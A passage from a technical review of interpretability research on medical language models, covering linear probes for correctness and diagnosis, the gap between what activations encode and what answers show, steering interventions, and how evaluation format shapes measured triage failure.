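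The probes' scores were also poor estimates of probability. Their mean calibration error, the typical gap between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true, was 0.341. For example, if answers with a score of 90% are correct only 60% of the time, the gap is 0.30. A standard correction reduced the mean error to 0.135, still well above the 0.05 that researchers usually consider good. The best threshold for Llama was 0.64 on textbook text, 0.97 on patients' questions and 0.04 on casual writing, so a clinic couldn't rely on a single threshold.

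Negation caused some of the most confident errors. The probe gave a score of 0.000 to a correct answer that said the drug bromocriptine was probably *not* the cause of a patient's symptoms. Other errors involved explanations that were medically plausible but did not fit the patient. For example, the probe fully accepted an explanation that fits rheumatoid arthritis for a patient with osteoarthritis.

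The probes' success across specialties is further evidence that they detect correctness rather than the identity of a disease. A probe for a particular kidney disease would be useless on questions about joints, but a correctness probe can work on questions about either. Some of the questions, such as one about the meaning of a p-value, don't involve a disease.

### What a probe can find in a random network

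Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, raise a more basic problem. A large enough network with random weights mixes its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of them. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network had about 100 outputs.

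High probe accuracy is therefore compatible with two very different situations. The property may account for most of the variation in the activations, or it may be one of countless things that a probe could extract from them. To tell these apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the prediction in reverse, from the properties to the activations:

*R²(reverse) = 1 − (variation that the properties fail to predict) / (total variation)*.

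They tested this on models that process images. For DINOv3, a model from Meta, they used drawings in which they knew the position of every person and animal. The forward probe explained 88% of the variation in these positions, compared with 33% for the same model with random weights. A better-tuned probe raised the random model's figure to 66%. In the reverse direction, the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the random model's.

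They also test whether the main directions of variation in the activations follow the properties, and whether a probe still works when the conditions change. For the second test, they redrew the scenes in a different visual style. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one.

They conclude that training creates real structure, but much less than the probe's accuracy suggests, and that this accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. They didn't experiment on language models, but they expect the tests to work on them too.

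The reverse test seems less suitable for diagnoses. Addison's disease is one of thousands of conditions that a model might represent, so it should account for a tiny share of the variation even if the model represents it very well. Transfer to new conditions and the comparison with random weights are more relevant. The comparison shows how much of a probe's score depends on what the model learned.

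A probe can also fail when the model has the relevant knowledge. Lee and colleagues cite work that found linear representations in two language models for relations whose terms often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for relations whose terms appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives. Probes for rare diseases might fail for the same reason.

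### Do hidden states contain more than the output shows?

Researchers often use successful probes to argue that models contain information that their outputs don't reveal. The two versions of one 2026 paper show how much this argument depends on how researchers read the model's output.

In the earlier version, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions as a direction, and chose the option whose activations extended furthest along it. This raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The paper concluded that the models' internal states contained more information about correctness than their outputs reflected.

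The current version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models instead of five. In all 36 comparisons outside TruthfulQA, the direction did worse than the best baseline that used answer letters.

The change in conclusion seems to come mainly from the stronger baseline. The earlier version scored each option by how likely its wording was after the question, without showing the model the alternatives, so a correct answer could lose because its wording was unusual. The lettered baseline shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", which is a much fairer test of which answer the model favours. TruthfulQA may be an exception because its popular misconceptions make wrong answers likely. But its correct answers may also sound more cautious, and the direction could be detecting that style.

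Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem with their logic questions. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200, half of which should have been "NO", while a probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96. This looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. But the researchers also measured the margin between the scores that the model gave to the two answers:

*margin = score for "YES" − score for "NO"*.

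Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model ranks both valid conclusions above the invalid ones, but it answers "YES" every time because every margin is above zero. The model's actual margins had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for Qwen3-8B.

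Other comparisons also found small gains from using activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding them to output-based measures improved the AUROC by 0.0016–0.0596. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted correctness better than simple features of the prompt did, but by at most about three percentage points. It also notes that a model needn't represent correctness, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the answer.

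Some evidence points the other way. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics from the activations of language models with 1–70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often beat the language model's written estimates, particularly for less common statistics. The labelled examples may have given the linear model an unfair advantage by revealing the typical range of answers. But this can't be the full explanation, because the method also beat the written estimates when it was trained only on other statistics. A written number also conveys less information than the probabilities behind it, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

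Even those probabilities can mislead if researchers elicit them poorly. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes prompts that quote a multiple-choice question and then ask how confident the model is in the answer. Some models followed the instruction inside the quoted question and began their replies with an answer letter, so the score did not measure their confidence. The paper also reports that one software package's standard confidence score ranked correct and incorrect answers no better than chance on MMLU, so a probe would look impressive by comparison.

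The evidence suggests that probes for correctness usually add little to what researchers can learn by reading the output properly. It is less informative about diagnoses that the text doesn't name. If a model gives a high probability to "Yes" when asked whether a patient has Addison's disease, it may have formed the diagnosis while reading the description, or only because the question suggested it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to measure the activations before the text mentions the disease.

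### An experiment that could show an unnamed diagnosis

A good test would use findings that have to be combined. The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases a hormone called ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands produce cortisol. Blood levels of the two hormones together usually show which gland is at fault:

| Cortisol | ACTH | Likely condition | Gland at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Addison's disease | Adrenal |
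| Low | Low | Pituitary failure | Pituitary |
| High | High | Cushing's disease | Pituitary |
| High | Low | Cortisol-producing adrenal tumour | Adrenal |

Researchers could write 100 vignettes about patients with fatigue, low mood and weak muscles, which can occur in all four conditions. They would make four versions of each, changing only the two results, so the versions for Addison's disease and pituitary failure would differ by one word. Each vignette would say that the patient takes no medicines, because steroid tablets can also lower both hormones. It would not name the conditions or glands, or mention darkened skin or high potassium, which point to Addison's disease on their own.

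A probe would then predict which gland is at fault from the activation at the end of the description, before any question about the diagnosis. A word-count baseline that adds up a weight for each word can't do this. The vignettes for Addison's disease and for an adrenal tumour contain "low" and "high" once each, while those for the pituitary conditions contain one of these words twice and the other not at all. The baseline therefore scores both adrenal conditions exactly halfway between the two pituitary conditions, so no cutoff can separate the adrenal cases from the pituitary ones.

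Even a linear baseline with separate inputs for the cortisol and ACTH results would fail. Let *C* and *A* be 1 when cortisol and ACTH are high and 0 when they are low, and let the score be *aC + bA + c*, with positive scores meaning "adrenal". The two adrenal conditions require *b + c > 0* and *a + c > 0*, which add up to *a + b + 2c > 0*. The two pituitary conditions require *c < 0* and *a + b + c < 0*, which add up to *a + b + 2c < 0*, so no values of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy all four inequalities.

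A more flexible text classifier or a random network could still learn the pattern by counting repeated words, so researchers should include both as baselines. For the final test, they should use unseen presentations, such as cases of women whose periods have stopped, written by a different author. These should give hormone levels as numbers beside their normal ranges, so that the words "low" and "high" no longer appear. Researchers should also check separately that the model can name the four conditions when asked, since a probe's failure would otherwise be hard to interpret.

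Success would show that the model had combined the two results, but the probe would identify only the gland. To look for the disease itself, researchers could train another probe on short sentences that name each condition without describing any findings, such as "She was diagnosed with Addison's disease last year." They would then test whether it picks the right condition from vignettes that contain only findings.

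The last step would be an intervention. Each vignette could end with "It would also be worth asking about". For Addison's disease, "salt cravings" would be a sensible continuation. For pituitary failure, "headaches" would make more sense, because a tumour pressing on nearby tissue is a common cause. Researchers would find the direction *v*, of length one, that separates the two diseases in the sentences that name them. They would then move an Addison's patient's activation *h* to the typical position for pituitary failure along that direction:

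*h′ = h + (s − v · h) v*,

where *s* is the average value of *v · h* for patients with pituitary failure. Because the direction comes from sentences without any test results, this is less likely than a full patch to carry over the ACTH result itself.

If the model uses the diagnosis, the push should make "salt cravings" less likely and "headaches" more likely, even though the patient's description hasn't changed. A push of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. A push towards an adrenal tumour should make signs of too much cortisol, such as easy bruising, more likely. If the model's questions changed to fit each disease, including for unseen presentations, the result would be hard to explain unless the model represented a diagnosis that the text didn't name.

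## Can a model register that a case is dangerous, miss it in its answer, and be corrected from within?

In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues reported in *Interpretability without actionability* that a small language model failed to flag more than half of the dangerous cases it read, although a probe could pick out nearly all of them from its activations. They call this a knowledge-action gap, meaning a difference between what researchers can decode from a model and what its answers show. They also tried four ways of correcting missed cases by intervening inside a model, and the best corrected about a quarter. The study is about how dangerous a case is, not which disease the patient has, but the same question arises for an unnamed diagnosis. If a model represents Addison's disease but its answer doesn't reflect this, can researchers use the representation to correct the answer?

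### What the study measured

The researchers used 400 short texts about patients. A physician wrote half of them, and the other half were anonymised messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled 144 of the texts as hazards and 256 as benign. The hazards included severe allergic reactions, dangerous drug combinations and suicide risk, but also privacy problems and patients not taking their prescriptions.

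Two models read the texts. Qwen 2.5 7B is a general-purpose open model from Alibaba, and Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, routes much of its computation through named concepts that people can inspect and edit. The prompt asked each model to identify any hazard and recommend an action. The models answered in free text because a fixed set of options can change triage results. A program counted an answer as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor".

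By this count, Qwen caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%). Steerling caught 51 hazards (35%) and wrongly flagged 78 benign cases (30%), so it flagged hazards only slightly more often than benign cases.

Basu and colleagues then trained linear probes at all 28 layers of Qwen, using the average activation across all the tokens of each text. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers subtracted Qwen's sensitivity, the share of hazards that its answers caught, from this figure:

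*0.982 − 0.451 = 0.531*.

They describe the result as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

### How large is the gap?

This subtraction mixes different measures, because AUROC reflects only ranking while sensitivity depends on a cut-off. A model could rank every hazard above every benign case and still catch only 45% of the hazards because it recommends urgent action too rarely.

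A fairer comparison uses the share of hazards caught, and on that measure the probe beat Qwen's answers by a wide margin. At layer 23, the probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, making 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of 144, or about 90%.

However, about half of Qwen's apparent misses came from how the program scored its answers. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person. It might recommend that someone "contact the patient's healthcare provider", while the program searched for "contact your provider". With a refined list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 0.451 to 0.729, or 105 of the 144 hazards. The gap in sensitivity is then between 17 and 27 percentage points, depending on how many of the probe's 15 errors were missed hazards. The paper reports the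 refined figure among its limitations, but its abstract gives only the 53-point gap.

Some of the remaining 39 misses may not be failures either. Of the 144 hazards, 37 concern privacy or prescription adherence. If a relative asks for a patient's records, a sensible reply would check whether the relative has permission, and it needn't contain an urgent phrase. The paper doesn't break down Qwen's misses by type of hazard, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

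The probe learned what these physicians counted as a hazard from 320 labelled cases at a time, whereas Qwen had only a short prompt. Part of the gap may therefore be due to Qwen's unfamiliarity with the physicians' labelling rule. Researchers could test this by putting a few labelled cases in Qwen's prompt, or by asking it for a hazard score and choosing the best cut-off. Both kinds of change removed much of a similar gap on the logic questions described earlier.

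### What the probe may have detected

The probe did almost as well before the model had done much processing. Its AUROC was 0.964 at layer 0, dipped to a low of 0.954 at layer 3, and never rose more than 0.02 above the layer 0 score. This early in the model, an average over all the tokens probably reflects little more than which words the text contains. A word-count baseline might therefore have come close to the probe, but the paper doesn't report one.

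A probe could also do well on this dataset by detecting where a text came from rather than whether it describes a hazard. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 benign ones, and these invented cases probably differ in style from the real messages.

Suppose a classifier knew only the source and gave every physician-written text a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case:

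| Hazard | Benign case | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Real message | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | Correct |
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | Tie |
| Real message | Real message | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | Tie |
| Real message | Physician-written | 12 × 68 = 816 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so

*AUROC = (24,816 + 11,232 / 2) / 36,864 ≈ 0.83*.

This classifier would score 0.83 without any information about the patients. One check would be to test the probe on each half of the data separately, but the paper and its appendix report separate results only for the models' answers.

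Even so, the overall result limits how poorly the probe could have scored in each half. If the 0.982 comes from ranking all the cases together, the probe misordered only about 660 pairs. If all of those were among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written texts, its AUROC in that half would still be about 0.92, so the source of the texts can't explain all of the probe's performance. The real messages form far fewer pairs, so the AUROC there could be as low as 0.70. That half is closer to clinical use, but it contains only 12 hazards.

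A similar calculation supports the researchers' main point. The 79 hazards that Qwen missed on the original reading form 20,224 pairs with the benign cases. Even if all the probe's errors involved missed hazards, it would still have ranked the hazard above the benign case in about 97% of these pairs. Qwen's activations therefore contained information that separates these hazards from the benign cases. It is less clear whether Qwen had recognised the danger, since the probe may have needed only the words of the cases to separate them.

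Basu and colleagues go further and suggest that the model in some sense "knows that it knows", because a direction separates the hazards Qwen flagged from those it missed, with an AUROC of 0.814. But the two groups may contain different kinds of hazard. Steerling, for example, caught seven of nine paediatric emergencies and none of ten problems with reconciling medication lists. If Qwen's detections were similarly uneven, a direction that separated emergencies from medication problems would also separate flagged hazards from missed ones, even if it represented nothing about Qwen's own behaviour.

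### Do newer models also fail to use warning signs?

Qwen 2.5 7B is a small model from 2024. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models read conversations between a triage nurse and a patient and chose one of five urgency levels, first from the opening lines and then from longer and longer parts of the conversation.

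The models' choices hardly improved with more of the conversation. On 50 simulated conversations, the researchers let the models and three emergency clinicians decide when they had enough information. The researchers then measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The clinicians all scored at least 0.887. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215.

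Yet when the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs in the later parts of the conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 for the least urgent. The models could therefore extract the relevant information. But in the four open models, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

This shows that the problem isn't confined to old or small models. But listing warning signs on request is a different task from triage, and the researchers didn't examine any activations, so the models may not have represented the signs while choosing a triage level.

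### Four attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues measured how many misses each intervention fixed and how many correct detections it lost. They tested concept steering on Steerling's answers to the physician-written cases and the other methods on Qwen's answers to all 144 hazards.

| Intervention | Misses fixed | Detections lost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | Random concepts: 26 fixed, 29 lost |
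| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | Random features: 0 fixed, 0 lost |
| "Activation patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| "Activation patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Learned direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Random direction: 7 fixed, 7 lost |
| Learned direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

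For concept steering, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and set them to a chosen value between 0 and 1. Oddly, switching these concepts off gave the best result. Even then, Steerling lost more detections than it gained, and steering random concepts had much the same effect.

The results look much like fresh random draws. At baseline, Steerling flagged 47 of the 132 physician-written hazards, or 36%. If each answer were redrawn with a 36% chance of counting as a detection, on average about 30 of the 85 misses would become detections and about 30 of the 47 detections would become misses. The random concepts turned 26 misses into detections and 29 detections into misses. Steerling's answers were so unreliable on this task that almost any disturbance could have appeared to repair some and damage others.

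By contrast, adjusting the sparse autoencoder's features changed no case from missed to detected or from detected to missed. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the 20 most strongly associated, first to their average level in the detected cases and then to twice that level.

The intervention that the paper calls activation patching doesn't copy an activation from another run. It is a form of steering that adds the difference of means between the hazards Qwen caught and those it missed, scaled to length one:

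*v = (h̄_caught − h̄_missed) / ‖h̄_caught − h̄_missed‖*.

They then added a multiple of *v* at layer 22. The learned direction, which they call a truthfulness separator vector, has the same formula at layer 23. The two methods are therefore much more alike than their names suggest, and they gave similar results.

At a push strength of 1, neither direction gained more detections than it lost. At strength 5, the learned direction had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction gained 3 and lost 9. This is decent evidence that the choice of direction mattered. The best result, a net gain of 15 at strength 10, has no random control because the researchers ran out of allotted computing time.

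The gain of 15 may also be too generous. The researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They also don't report how many benign cases the steered model flagged. Steering that made Qwen more likely to flag every patient would fix misses and lose few detections, but it would raise many false alarms. The original keyword list also missed about 40 genuine detections, so some of the "repairs" may only be changes in wording, such as from "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor".

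### Was the model hard to correct, or were the tools weak?

Basu and colleagues explain each failure separately. In Steerling, 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, so they think the concepts contribute too little to affect the answer. For the sparse autoencoder, they suggest that later layers of Qwen compensated for a change at one layer. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" never came near the top of the logit lens rankings, and they argue from this that Qwen represents danger in a distributed way. They think the learned direction captures only part of what separates a hit from a miss.

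Some of these explanations are weaker than they look. Steerling has 33,732 of these named concepts, so 0.08% of them is still about 27 per case, and most concepts should be inactive on any one text. The paper describes them as medical, but *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates the model with a concept for legal relations between landlords and tenants, which is irrelevant to a patient with an allergic reaction. The logit lens result is also unsurprising, because the researchers applied the lens to the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, and few replies begin with "ambulance".

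The main alternative explanation is that the tools were too weak to show what a better intervention could do. This seems most likely for the sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained it on 62,662 activations from the 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token. With so many active at once, each feature is unlikely to represent a single clear concept.

The paper says that no ready-made autoencoder was available for this Qwen model. But *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) had already released some, trained on 500 million activations, about 8,000 times as many as the paper used. It studied a version of Qwen that gave harmful answers on many subjects after further training on bad medical advice. Removing ten features at one layer significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers while the text stayed coherent. So later layers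 don't always cancel out a change at a single layer, at least for this kind of behaviour.

The choice of features also matters, because a feature can be more active in hazardous cases without affecting the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), studying harmful behaviour in a model, first select features by how much their activation changes, then steer with each one to measure its effect on the output. Basu and colleagues did only the equivalent of the first step.

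Even random features had no effect, which is also strange. The researchers say they rebuilt the activations through the autoencoder's decoder, and an imperfect reconstruction would usually change at least a few answers. Perhaps the changes to the activations were too small to matter, or a fault in the code kept them from reaching the model. A test on a behaviour known to respond to steering would have helped rule this out, but the paper doesn't report one.

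Steerling was a poor choice for a different reason. The triage task depended on an instruction, but Nguyen notes that Steerling is a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. In Nguyen's own tests of 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each, adding a concept raised the score for how well the text expressed it from 0.015 to 0.783. Nguyen added concepts only at positions where the model hadn't yet chosen a word, whereas Basu and colleagues changed them at every position.

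Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that the model has about 100,000 further concepts, learned without labels, and a residual pathway for everything else. Editing 20 named concepts leaves all of these untouched. Still, getting a model to write about landlords is much easier than getting it to judge danger correctly, so the company's results don't show that better concept steering would have fixed the triage errors.

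The study shows that these particular interventions didn't work well, but its suggestion that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models goes well beyond the evidence.

### A more careful test on exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested many more settings and included the missing check on the code. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and the MedQA medical exam questions. The probes tested for whether an answer was correct, not for a disease or for danger.

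Liu had the model answer each of 10,178 training questions ten times. If at least six of the ten responses were correct, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", which made up about 31% of all wrong responses. In these cases the model went wrong in a long response to a question it could usually answer, so they are good candidates for repair.

A probe on the last token of a finished response told overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing "other error" would give 66.7%, and the probe identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. The abstract reports the 71.6% as "balanced accuracy", which gives both groups equal weight, but the body of the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. A probe that compared overthinking with correct responses did better, at 81.5%.

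Liu then tried 29 versions of steering, varying the direction, layer and strength, on 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved the model's accuracy. The best raised it by 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and several made it clearly worse. Steering at three or five layers at once didn't help either, although Basu and colleagues had suggested that changing several layers might overcome the compensation they suspected.

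The steering certainly affected the model, changing 38–56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely. Liu also used the same code to steer the model towards refusing requests, and refusals on 50 borderline prompts rose from 4 to 9 at the best setting. Seven prompts produced more refusals when the model was steered towards refusal than when it was steered in the opposite direction, and none produced fewer. The effect is small, but it makes a coding fault an unlikely explanation.

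Liu's explanation is that the direction for overthinking overlaps with directions the model needs to answer the question. To measure this, Liu split each error direction *v* into a part shared with the other kinds of error and a part of its own:

*specificity = ‖v − v_shared‖² / ‖v‖²*.

Suppose *v* has length one, with a component of 0.94 along the shared direction and 0.34 at right angles to it. Its specificity is 0.34², or about 0.12, close to the 0.119 found for overthinking. Pushing against overthinking therefore mostly means pushing along a general direction from incorrect to correct responses. The specificity for refusal was 0.999.

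That general push lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations also lowered accuracy, by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu acknowledges that these results could mean either that the direction overlaps with useful processing or that the model depends on the direction itself. Two examples, refusal and overthinking, are too few to show that specificity predicts whether steering will work.

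Timing may be just as important. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, close to chance, at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The signal developed as the model wrote its response, so the model has already made the error by the time the probe can detect it. A direction taken from finished responses may also be a poor guide to what should change halfway through the reasoning.

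Liu trained a small network to change each activation according to its content, which did slightly better than adding the same direction every time. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. This suggests that some of the information is usable, but the gain is small, and accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, though it took ten times as much computation.

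### Using the same signal to abstain

Liu also trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct, so that the system could withhold answers that were likely to be wrong. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best simple measure of the model's uncertainty. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores, its accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points to 72.3%.

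The probe is useful but far from reliable, because it misorders about 39% of pairs of right and wrong answers (an AUROC of about 0.61). Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but that prompt also made its answers less accurate.

Abstaining can work where steering fails because the probe only needs to detect something that tends to accompany wrong answers, whether or not it causes them. If wrong answers tended to involve confused explanations, for example, a probe could detect the confusion, but removing the signs of confusion from the activations wouldn't supply the missing medical reasoning.

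### Correcting only some of the answers

Fixed steering applies much the same adjustment to every case, including those the model already gets right. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) instead decide for each document whether to intervene. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge notes showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. They used the logit lens to measure the margin between "Yes" and "No" at every layer.

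They compared the margin at an earlier layer with the margin at the last layer. They strengthened the model's preference if both layers favoured the same answer and that preference had grown enough. They pushed towards "No" if both layers favoured "Yes" but the preference had hardly grown. In all other cases, including those where the layers disagreed, they left the answer alone.

The selective correction fixed 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct answers. On the part of the data where Sakib and colleagues could compare methods directly, it produced a net gain of 146 correct answers, compared with 3 for a standard form of fixed steering. When they applied the correction to every document instead of selectively, the share of correct "Yes" answers that it broke rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

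So activations can help to correct clinical answers, at least on this task. But the method changes the final scores for "Yes" and "No", and uses the activations only to decide which answer to favour. In many of the errors it fixed, the scores already favoured the right answer but the model had written something else. The method may therefore often have corrected a failure to turn the score into the matching written answer, which is a smaller problem than failing to recognise a disease. And because the notes often name the diseases, the results are weak evidence about unnamed diagnoses.

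### Why Claude's answer could still change

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, inhibiting the preeclampsia features changed the model's preferred question from one about visual disturbances to one about decreased appetite. The failures in Qwen and Llama don't necessarily conflict with this result, because the experiments tested different things.

The Claude experiment disrupted a good answer, which only requires removing something the answer depends on. Repairing a wrong answer is harder because researchers have to supply whatever was missing and leave the rest of the reasoning intact. Liu's results illustrate the difference, since steering changed up to 56% of the model's answers without making them more accurate overall.

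The two teams also chose their targets differently. The team studying Claude traced a path from the preeclampsia features to the next word, then inhibited the features on that path. Basu and colleagues chose features and directions because they differed between groups of cases, without first checking that Qwen used them.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. The Claude experiment measured the next few words for one textbook patient, from a set of traces the researchers selected for publication. Qwen had to write a whole reply about each of 144 varied hazards, and Llama had to reason through more than a thousand exam questions. One successful intervention is compatible with a low average success rate. Even the learned direction in Qwen fixed 19 cases, any of which would look impressive by itself.

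A closer comparison would be to activate the preeclampsia features in cases where Claude misses preeclampsia. The correction would also have to leave Claude's answers about similar patients without the disease unchanged, because making Claude suspect preeclampsia in everyone wouldn't help a doctor.

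## Why does clinical information inside a model fail to reach its answer?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. A month later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of its triage in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the test as the first independent evaluation of the tool's safety. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that the researchers used 60 vignettes from 21 specialties, each in 16 versions, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health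 Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

The news site Digital Health Insights describes a patient with symptoms of early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health explained the danger and then advised the patient to wait. This knowledge-action gap was visible in the tool's written response, whereas researchers needed a probe to find the gap in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The test had an exam-like format in which ChatGPT Health had to write an explanation of up to 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

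### What the 51.6% consists of

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes, the only ones for which D was the sole acceptable answer. These four describe two patients, each with and without measurements such as test results. One patient has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each vignette had 16 versions, which gave 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of them.

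Of the 33 emergencies ChatGPT Health missed, 28 were among the 32 asthma cases and only 5 were among the 32 ketoacidosis cases. A clinician who took part in the replication doubted that D was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because it depends heavily on one debatable case.

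### The replication and its reversal

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't use ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested other recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first study, which used 17 scenarios they wrote themselves, five models chose the correct level 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when they answered ordinary messages freely.

The difference was very large for one asthma scenario. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in all 25 attempts when they answered in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper reported only this study, and its title attributed triage failure to the evaluation format rather than the models' capability.

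A second, more faithful study reversed the overall result. The researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes in their standard version. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might write it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Answers at an acceptable level | Emergencies under-triaged |
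|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

In the case of ketoacidosis without test results, the models chose D in all 12 attempts when they had to answer the patient's message with one letter. When they answered the same message in free text, one judge scored 3 of the 12 answers as D and the other scored 6. The models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if they couldn't check or the readings were high. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency plans, so they often scored such answers as C.

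The models clearly recognized the danger, and the information reached these free-text answers, but the four-level scale had no category for a conditional plan. About 60% of all free-text answers to patients' messages made urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could reply.

This doesn't show that the free-text advice was as good as a firm D. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so they may have given less urgent advice in prose, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of scoring. A patient who can't test ketones might also overlook the last part of a conditional plan. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe, but the sample was small and the researchers chose some of the cases for their difficulty.

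The replication also did not test ChatGPT Health directly. On the standard versions of the four emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed once. The six other models missed 8 of 48 in the same format, all on the asthma vignette without measurements. With so few cases, these rates are compatible with similar performance.

### The same patient in two formats

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, a team with some of the same researchers looked inside smaller models to find where the format starts to matter. They gave Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B the same 60 vignettes, in patients' wording. The prompt either ended with the patient's question or continued with the four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

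| Model | One letter | Free text | One letter, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 75.4% |

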